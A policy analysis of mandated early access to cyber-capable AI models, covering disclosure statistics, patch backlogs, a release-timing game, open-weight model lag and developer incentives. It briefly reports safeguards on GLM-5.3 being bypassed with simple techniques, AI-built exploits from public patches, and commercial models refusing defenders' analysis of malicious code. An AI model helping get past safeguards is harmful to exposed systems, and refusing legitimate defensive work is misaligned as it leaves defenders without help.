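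Still, publishing many more flaws, mostly together with fixes, does not seem to have helped attackers much in the first few months. There is no sign that they exploited the additional flaws, even though the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds.

The evidence that early access prevented attacks is weaker. Only eight Chinese vulnerabilities in the main window were exploited within three months, and the Glasswing firms together had about four zero-days a month. With so few cases, the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the lower exploitation rate "suggestive rather than established". Before the launch, attackers had largely developed the zero-days they used between April and September, so any preventive effect would probably take longer to appear.

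### Outside researchers moved to other code

Many independent researchers earn bounties by finding flaws in large companies' products. Once those companies had Mythos Preview, the researchers faced strong competition. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had earned at least one credit in 2024 and compared those who had worked mainly on Glasswing firms' code with those who had not.

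A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers were no less likely to be active in a given month than before, so they seem to have moved to other vendors' code instead of giving up.

Giving a model to Microsoft may help weaker vendors, since it could free a skilled person to examine a smaller company's product. If so, the usual comparison would understate the benefits of early access, because some of them would reach firms outside the programme.

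But the numbers are small. Mosk identified 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code. For this group, the drop amounts to about one fewer Glasswing flaw per researcher every two years. The gain elsewhere is about one extra flaw per researcher every three years, or fewer than 30 a month for the whole group, whereas the whole CVE catalogue has grown by about 9,000 a month in 2026, according to figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some of the apparent shift may also predate the launch, because these researchers' output on Glasswing code was already declining during 2025.

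It is also unclear which of the "other vendors" benefited. They range from Oracle and Samsung to hobbyists who write website plugins, and the study does not break down the gains by vendor size.

### What Anthropic and Mozilla counted

Company figures cover some of what public records miss. Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly a month. Mosk's estimate of 36 extra disclosures a month per firm comes to only about 470 across the 13 firms. Both figures can be right, since most of the partners' finds were still secret. But outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 were real or how many the partners have fixed, because Anthropic did not publish those numbers.

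Anthropic did publish these figures for its separate scan of open-source projects. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious in that scan. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. If the same share of the partners' 10,000 were real and serious, the total would be about 6,200, but that share may well have been higher or lower for partners checking their own code.

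Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them serious, yet Mosk's data contain no published Cloudflare vulnerabilities for April or May. Cloudflare mostly runs software on its own machines, so it can repair many flaws without telling customers to install anything. Early access may therefore have helped some companies a great deal without any effect on public vulnerability records.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gives the clearest account of flaws that a recipient both found and fixed. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found for Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that 180 of the 271 were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all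 sources in April 2026.

Mozilla was unusually well prepared. It built its search system on its existing testing infrastructure, ran many searches in parallel, and had software to remove duplicates, track bugs and check patches before a release. The tenfold increase therefore reflects differences in scale and method between the two efforts, as well as a better model. A volunteer project that got the same model would lack this infrastructure and software.

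Counts like these show that Mythos Preview can find hundreds of real flaws in mature, heavily tested software, and that a strong team can fix them within a release. They don't show what the same team would have found with a public model and equal effort, or what an ordinary recipient would achieve. Anthropic chose both the partners and which results to highlight, and a partner that found little had no reason to publicize it.

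Pesoli and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing such results also report the numbers of raw, submitted and accepted candidates, the hours spent checking them, and whether each flaw was repaired. These are sensible requests, and a government that funds early access could ask for the same information.

### Whether repair is now the limit

If repair is now the bottleneck, as Anthropic argues, giving a model to someone who already has more reports than they can handle may achieve nothing.

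Pesoli and colleagues make the argument with a simple cost model:

$$C_{total} = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T$$

The terms are the resources needed to find candidate flaws, validate them, establish their impact, prepare a repair, and get the maintainers to prioritise, review and release it. With AI, finding candidates takes very few resources. The resources needed for the other steps have fallen less, and somebody has to supply them for each flaw.

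In an earlier Firefox project, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6, of which 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all of them would then cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each real vulnerability, not including the cost of fixing it. This is only an illustration, but free access to the model would not reduce the cost of checking its reports.

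Open-source software does have a backlog. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks the flaws of all severities that its models have found in this software, and Coopersmith (2026) preserved some of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
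| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number awaiting a patch tripled. In May, Anthropic could reasonably point out that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for preparing a fix. By November, the early reports were all more than five months old, well past that period. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 40% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some fixes that projects release quietly and has since removed duplicates from its totals.

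Some criticism of these figures goes too far. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". That count comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, while the dashboard total is 629. The ledger probably lags, since *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) notes that Anthropic published it in May and did not update it until about the start of September.

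Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also treats more than 1,600 of these duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, which the definition does not support. VulnCheck is right, though, to question the dashboard's 94.2% "true positive" rate. Anthropic's definition of the rate includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers will not fix, so it overstates how many useful reports maintainers get.

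Much of the backlog forms before maintainers see anything. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, a free service that sends projects the model's findings without waiting for a person to check them.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, signed up in October. On 5 November the project received one email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. By 9 November, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports. Curl had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess the other nine. So about one in four of the reports that curl had assessed described a real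 vulnerability, close to the earlier Firefox rate.

The service shifted the work of reviewing those reports from Anthropic to curl's maintainers. They had volunteered, and each report came with a way to reproduce the problem and often a suggested patch. Stenberg thought that other people with AI tools would probably have found and reported the same flaws separately. Maintainers with less time than curl's may be unable to accept even this kind of help. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as being for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

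Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster than open-source maintainers. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the publicly available Opus 4.7 model. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses' ability to fix their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Mozilla's 271 fixes also suggest that organizations move faster when they repair their own code.

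The claim that repair is the limit is therefore right for many volunteer projects but too broad for defenders in general. Large vendors have handled at least a doubling of published flaws without slowing down, although their private queues may be growing. Finding flaws may also still be the main obstacle in code that outsiders cannot easily search, such as the private source code of a company that makes pump controllers, even though open-source projects have a backlog.

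### No measured results from trailing defenders

Mosk, Anthropic, VulnCheck, and Pesoli and colleagues report no measured results from a utility or a hospital. The evidence on small open-source projects is little better. Anthropic's dashboard combines 680 projects without separating them by size or staffing, and curl is a single, unusually well-organised project.

Mosk's method counts flaws in the products a firm makes, so it could not detect most of the benefits to such organisations anyway. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 13 firms with access, and it published no vulnerabilities in the period. A hospital would probably publish none either, however much the model helped it. Anthropic also reports in its May update that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. This is a single anecdote, but a count of vulnerabilities would not include that kind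 of benefit.

Utilities and hospitals may already benefit indirectly from early access, because they run software from Microsoft, Cisco and other Glasswing members. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, hospitals are protected from it once they install the update, so the organisations that update most slowly benefit least. This supports giving large suppliers early access, but it does not show that a hospital would benefit from having the model itself.

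Direct evidence would have to come from measures that suit these organisations, such as how long they take to install urgent fixes, how many vulnerable machines they leave exposed to the internet, and how often attackers break in. Programmes such as OpenAI's credits for water systems could provide it. If more utilities qualify than a programme can support at once, its managers could choose the first group at random and compare it with the utilities still waiting. Break-ins are probably too rare to give a clear answer within a year, but a difference in how quickly utilities install fixes could appear within months.

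## Deciding how long the head start should be

A law requiring early access would have to set how long defenders get a new model before everyone else does. Their actual head start may be shorter than that window if attackers get an equal capability elsewhere, or longer if safeguards stop attackers from misusing the released model. A window of several months seems justified for a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor, but nobody can yet calculate exactly how long it should be.

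### The release game

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of an AI model as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first. It can release the new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of weeks, up to 48, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then race over the same flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

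The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, but the exploit does less damage as more users install the patch. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit from it.

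The developer picks the window $W$ with the highest payoff:

$$U_{Lab}(W) = u_{Def}(W) - c_{delay} \times \ell(W)$$

- $u_{Def}$ is the defender's welfare. It is negative, because it counts the expected damage from attacks plus a small cost for each step the defender takes. One unit of damage is one week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched.
- $\ell$ is the number of weeks the attacker goes without the new model. It is zero for immediate release, $W$ for a window of $W$ weeks, and 48 if the developer never releases the model.
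- $c_{delay}$ is what each of those weeks costs the developer, for example in lost sales.

A longer window makes the defender better off, but each extra week eventually helps less than the one before, while the harm from delay grows steadily. The best window ends when another week would do more harm than it prevents.

### A worked example

Landolt and colleagues estimate these chances of completing each step in a given week:

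| Step | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a published patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes an average of 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks. An attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks to reach an exploit. A defender with the same model needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks to ship a fix, where the final 1 is the week needed to ship a tested patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs about 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 12 weeks to reach an exploit.

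The same rates also give the chance that the defender ships a fix for a single flaw before the attacker has an exploit:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's average time | Defender's average time | Chance the defender is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 38% |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 25% |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 49% |

Giving both sides the better model makes the defender faster but less likely to win, because the attacker speeds up more. Giving it to the defender alone roughly doubles the defender's chances compared with releasing it to everyone. The main result of the game is that the gap between the two sides' models protects the defender, not how good the models are. Even with the gap, the defender loses about half of these races.

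This simple version leaves out slow installation and attacks built from published fixes. Landolt and colleagues assume a patch takes 63 days to reach all users, so a fix that ships in week 10 isn't fully installed until about week 19. At their rates, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about three and a half weeks to turn a published patch into an exploit, and only 38% of machines would have the patch by then. An attacker with Opus 4.6 would need about six weeks, by which time 65% of machines would have it.

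The real delay can be much shorter. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, used published fixes to break into six recent Firefox releases. Mozilla had published the fixes in Firefox's source code but had not yet shipped them, so no ordinary user had the patch when the exploit was ready. The attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and a victim only had to load a web page.

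### Where the 168 days come from

The full game includes both installation and attacks built from patches. When there are two flaws, the best window for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate release, this window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth.

Each week of delay subtracts 0.05 units, so a 24-week delay subtracts 1.2 units and leaves a net gain of about 2.3. If the attacker never got beyond Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare would improve by 3.75 units. A 24-week window therefore provides about 93% of the possible benefit, before subtracting the loss from delay. Another 24 weeks would subtract a further 1.2 units and add less than 0.3.

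In this game, the best head start is 12 weeks (84 days) with one flaw and 24 weeks (168 days) with two. The answer doubles partly because each side can take only one step a week. Real defenders have thousands of flaws and can run many AI agents at once, so legislators should not put either figure into a statute on the strength of this game.

Four of its assumptions matter most.

**A panel of language models estimated the success rates.** Landolt and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and asked each to turn benchmark results into weekly rates. Nobody has measured how often a real team with Mythos Preview finds a given flaw in a week. The PHP case suggests that the rates could be quite inaccurate. Calif had a working exploit 12 days after starting its audit, and the maintainers then took 71 days to release a fix. In the game,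 each step takes about seven weeks. This is only one flaw, and it was awkward to fix, but both errors make the defender's position look better than it was.

Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values, found the band in which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum, and picked a value inside that band. A cost of 0.05 means that withholding the model for 20 weeks is as bad as one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. A developer losing large sales might put the cost much higher, which would shorten the best window. The formula also counts all the damage defenders suffer as a loss to the developer, though a real company has less reason to care about all of it.

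The game assumes that the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 until the developer releases Mythos Preview, and cannot steal the new model, buy access through a reseller or download a rival's model. This probably makes the window look more useful than it is. Another simplification has the opposite effect. In the game, release gives attackers the model's full capability, whereas a hosted model with good safeguards would refuse many of their requests.

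**The game has only one defender.** It gets the model on the first day and starts work immediately. The game therefore leaves out trailing defenders, such as a utility company waiting for approval or a maintainer with a backlog. Landolt and colleagues list differences between defenders as a subject for future work.

The case for having some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random, a head start was the best policy in 95% of trials for the Mythos Preview release, and in at least 80% for three earlier upgrades. They did not test what happens when the attacker can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

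The best length also changed between upgrades. For a single flaw, the median was 25 weeks for the upgrade from GPT-4o to o4-mini, but only 11 or 12 weeks for the two most recent upgrades. A fixed number of days could therefore go out of date within a few model generations.

### How soon attackers get an equal model

Open-weight models are the easiest alternative source to study. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared them with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

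The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI has fewer network tests, so it regards that result as weaker evidence.

It also warned that the lag might not hold for the big jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April, and for a while it did not. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body.) On 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never built an exploit that could run an attacker's own code, while the best models built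 one for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

GLM-5.3 then closed much of the gap. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in defending its own restricted release. But Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) also reports close exploit counts, with 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview.

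The weights came out about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had started a 168-day window on the day of the announcement, attackers could have downloaded a roughly comparable model more than three weeks before the window closed.

Other measures give a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six or seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. But Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws.

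| Open-weight model | What the comparison covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Building exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | Under 5 months behind Mythos Preview |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index (Barry) | 6–7 months |

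A trailing model can be further behind in overall capability than in cyber skill. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall.

These results can all be right, because a model may catch up at one skill but not another. According to KrASIA, Z.ai itself said GLM-5.3 was better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation. A regulator setting a window for a vulnerability-finding system should give more weight to the lag in finding flaws and building exploits than to general rankings.

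### Whether defenders finish in time

A lag of five months is useful only to defenders who finish their work within it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a welfare model around this point. Withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other way to get the capability. A state agency might steal the model, train its own on a rival's outputs, or use a foreign release, while a small utility can do none of these. If well-equipped attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding gives those attackers an advantage.

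Giving selected defenders early access avoids some of that harm, but only if they put protections in place before the window closes and before attackers find a substitute. Commey gives the probability of this as:

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of the window in years, $\mu$ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, and $\lambda_S$ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months.

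Suppose attackers need five and a half months on average, the middle of AISI's range. Commey's illustrative figure for selected defenders is a rate of 2.5, or just under five months on average. A slow defender might take two years. The formula then gives:

| Window | Selected defender (about 5 months) | Slow defender (2 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 2% |
| 90 days | 37% | 9% |
| 168 days | 47% | 13% |
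| No end date | 53% | 19% |

The two-week head start in the table is close to what Google gave its partners with Gemini 4 and what Z.ai gave its own partners, but it would rarely be enough for anyone.

Once the window reaches a few months, how fast defenders deploy fixes matters more than how long the window lasts. If selected defenders worked twice as fast, a 90-day window would succeed 58% of the time, more often than an endless window at their old speed. For a slow defender, even an endless window fails about four times in five. A government that wants to protect water utilities would therefore probably get more from paying engineers to install fixes than from adding three months to the window.

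The percentages are rough. The formula gives attackers some chance of finding a substitute in the first week, although a foreign laboratory is more likely to release one after some months. Some attackers may also get a usable model earlier or later than the open-weight release date. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, which would stop many criminals, while a spy agency might have stolen an equally capable model much earlier.

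Commey also compares the overall welfare of four policies: keeping a model under controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication of the weights, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. With Commey's illustrative starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best. But that is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate publication with safeguards came first in 44% of cases and the defender-first window in 31%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they show that the ranking is sensitive to the assumed values but don't show which policy is likely to be right.

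### Whether a 90-day hold achieves much

A legislator might well start with 90 days, which is also the usual deadline for fixing a reported vulnerability. The objection is that 90 days is too short for defenders to both write a fix and get it installed. In the worked example, the average defender ships a fix in week 10, so only about 30% of machines would have it when the hold ended. PHP's fix would have left only one week for installation if the 90 days had begun at the start of Calif's audit.

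However, much of the benefit comes after the hold ends. In the game, an attacker who gets the model on day 90 still needs about seven weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit. By then, a fix that shipped in week 10 would have reached nearly everyone. An attacker who works from the published patch would be faster and would reach many users before they had installed it. Even so, more users would be safe than if the attacker had had the model from the start.

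Ninety days is also close to the 84 days that Landolt and colleagues find best for a single flaw. It seems a reasonable minimum head start for a big jump in capability, provided that recipients can start immediately, since a month of waiting for approval would leave them with 60 days.

### Whether open-weight models make the window pointless

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open-weight models had caught up and that the most dangerous capabilities could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. ORF Middle East similarly argues that American restrictions shifted the lead in open models to Chinese laboratories without reducing attacks, and that most countries and companies may have to build their defences on the Chinese models.

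If this is right, early access has two problems. Attackers do not have to wait for the window to end, and defenders do not need the restricted model, because both can download something nearly as good. AISI also found that the open models were cheaper. One long network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Aspen Digital cites other evaluations in which GLM-5.2 performed well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

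Open models have already helped defenders where closed ones failed. After AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused to handle the malicious code. They finished the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, as Commey recounts. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai has argued more generally that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools, not only the customers whom closed-model companies select.

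Uren's argument was premature in June, because a month later Kimi K3 still could not build any of the full exploits that the best closed models could. The argument became much stronger at the end of August. Fasano and colleagues could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. After that, holding back Mythos Preview itself would have done little to stop a competent attacker.

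According to the "adaptation buffer" argument, the months before a capability spreads are valuable even if restriction eventually fails. The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its spread to everyone. The eventual spread is the reason to act during this time, since defenders know roughly what attackers will have in five months and can use it on their own systems first. AISI makes this argument when it describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time.

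The buffer also renews itself as long as closed models keep improving. By Barry's measure, the best closed models were again more than half a year ahead when GLM-5.3 appeared. A defender with the newest model can look for flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss, even though anyone can now find the flaws that the previous generation of closed models could find.

The argument's weak point is that a buffer protects only those who use it. Glasswing's large vendors fixed many more flaws during their buffer, but most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known patch by November. The buffer has ended, and those projects now face better-equipped attackers with much of the patching still to do.

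So far there is little sign of the wave of attacks one might expect. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is mildly reassuring, but victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and serious attacks can take months to prepare or discover.

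### Writing the window into a rule

A rule could set a minimum head start of about 90 days for models that clearly exceed what attackers can already get, and let a regulator extend it to about six months when the gain in capability is large. Small upgrades would need a shorter head start or none. The head start should begin when recipients can use the model, because otherwise a developer could use it up on applications and identity checks.

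Commey suggests tying early access to milestones such as testing patches, protecting important systems and covering open-source dependencies. These measure progress better than elapsed time does, but early access that ended only when every recipient had finished might never end. A maximum length would prevent this and limit the burden on the developer and on everyone waiting for the model.

The regulator should review the head start as soon as a comparable open-weight model appears. Commey considers a state attacker that already has a substitute for the restricted model. Restricting the model does not reduce that attacker's capability but still deprives defenders of a tool, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by less capable attackers, or enough lasting harm, to outweigh that loss. Once anyone can download an equal model without effective safeguards, those less capable attackers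 have it too. The regulator should then usually give many more defenders access quickly, since a longer wait would mostly hold back people who follow the rules.

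## Judging whether developers would share enough without a duty

Developers have good commercial reasons to give large, well-known companies early access, and they would probably keep doing so without a law. They have much weaker reasons to help a volunteer maintainer or a small water utility. A duty is therefore easiest to justify for work that protects many people who will never pay the developer.

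### What developers gain

Early access is good marketing. Paulo Shakarian, an AI professor at Syracuse University, thinks Glasswing builds Anthropic's brand and appeals to chief security officers (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). Early access can also lead to sales, since participants who used up their credits would pay roughly five times the price of Opus. Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, links a boom in demand for Claude to the release of Mythos. But Anthropic's revenue had already jumped by an implied 58% in March, before the announcement, so Mythos probably explains only part of the boom.

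Holding the model back may also have cost Anthropic less than it seemed. Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs told Nolan that Anthropic probably lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos to everyone, and Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* makes the same argument. If they are right, Anthropic gave up few sales in April, and a developer with plenty of chips would give up more by holding a model back. Voluntary head starts may then shrink as capacity grows. Google's short leads in October fit this explanation, but close competition with OpenAI could account for them equally well.

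Developers also rely on the software they help to repair. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that this reliance and public relations give AI companies a limited incentive to invest in defence. A company wants to limit its own liability and bad press, which is a narrower aim than protecting a country. An attack damages a developer's reputation only if somebody traces it to that developer's model, which victims often can't do.

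Sharing has not reliably earned developers goodwill with regulators. Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, and in June the US government still made it suspend its two strongest models. Before the suspension, according to the think tank CEPA, the White House had opposed Anthropic's request to extend Mythos access to more trusted organisations. Limits on access therefore sometimes came from the government rather than the developer.

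Anthropic's legal form gives it another reason to share. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its stock market prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After the listing, a company run by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors would struggle to stop Anthropic from spending money on defenders. But this structure doesn't give defenders such as water utilities a right to access. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that democratic societies should not have to depend on corporate leaders' restraint, because the next such model may come from a company that prefers rapid release.

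### What sharing costs them

The direct costs are support and lost sales. Surnow notes that restricting Mythos greatly reduced Anthropic's potential customer base. The weakest recipients cost the most to support, since a bank's engineers can work from documentation while a utility may need someone to explain which equipment it can safely scan. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), an early proposal for differential access, suggests that developers offer early access and technical support where they have a strong relationship with a defender. That is a sensible start, but few trailing defenders have such a relationship.

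Competition makes it harder for developers to delay a release. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for the industry to slow down. If Anthropic feels pressure to release, companies less interested in slowing down will feel it too.

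*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers agree on a standard practice, such as giving major software makers 90 days with a new tool. But each developer would gain by shortening its own window while its rivals kept theirs. A law could prevent this by requiring the same window from every developer, although a foreign developer outside its reach could still release first.

### Theft and copying

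Every recipient gives intruders another possible way in. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, using a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems. Intruders like these can use the model until the developer notices, but they don't get a copy of it.

The risk rises quickly with the number of recipients. As an invented example, suppose each recipient had a 1 in 200 chance of letting an intruder in during a year. The chance of at least one intrusion that year would be about 63% with 200 recipients and over 99% with 1,000.

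Developers also worry about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* recounts Anthropic's evidence that three Chinese companies used Claude this way through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. According to The Next Web, restricting access slows defenders in allied countries, but opening it helps rivals copy the model.

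Distillation is a good reason to delay general release, but a weaker reason to refuse vetted defenders. A developer can watch 200 known organisations closely and would notice if a water utility started asking millions of questions about unrelated code. Close monitoring would be harder under a duty that admitted tens of thousands of small organisations after a quick identity check. The developer could instead search for vulnerabilities on their behalf and share only the findings or fixes, which would give a rival very little to train on.

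### Liability for misuse and for bad fixes

It is unclear who pays for the harm when somebody uses a model in an attack. Surnow writes that cases against OpenAI are still in progress and that Anthropic escaped repercussions for a 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether AI companies should pay for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only for harm they failed to take reasonable care to prevent. Courts might also divide the blame among the model's developer, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user.

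Liability could encourage or discourage sharing. A developer that expects to pay for attacks made with its model has a reason to help the likely victims before they are attacked. But if it also expects to pay when a vetted recipient misuses the model, or when a patch the model suggested crashes a hospital's servers, it has a reason to share less. Strict liability would strengthen that reason, because careful vetting would be no defence. Under a duty to share, a developer would have to admit some recipients it would rather refuse, so it could reasonably ask for protection from liability if they misused the model.

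Lawsuits also can't make a developer take full account of a very large disaster. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance, so it has less reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly so that they would monitor each other. This would make more money available for compensation, but a break-in at one small utility probably wouldn't qualify as a catastrophe.

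### The public-good argument

A secure shared software library is close to what economists call a public good. Everyone who uses it is safer, protecting one user doesn't reduce the protection of another, and a developer that helps repair it cannot charge them all. The developer therefore gets only a small part of the benefit and will tend to do less of this work than would be best for everyone.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer can scan a little-known library, check the results and help write the fixes for $200,000. Without this work, there is a 10% chance of an attack that costs the library's users $50 million in total. With it, the chance falls to 4%, which saves users an expected $3 million. The developer runs 1% of the affected systems, so its share of the saving is $30,000. It also gains $20,000 from publicity and new customers. It would spend $200,000 to gain $50,000,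 so it has no commercial reason to do the work, even though everyone together would be $2.8 million better off.

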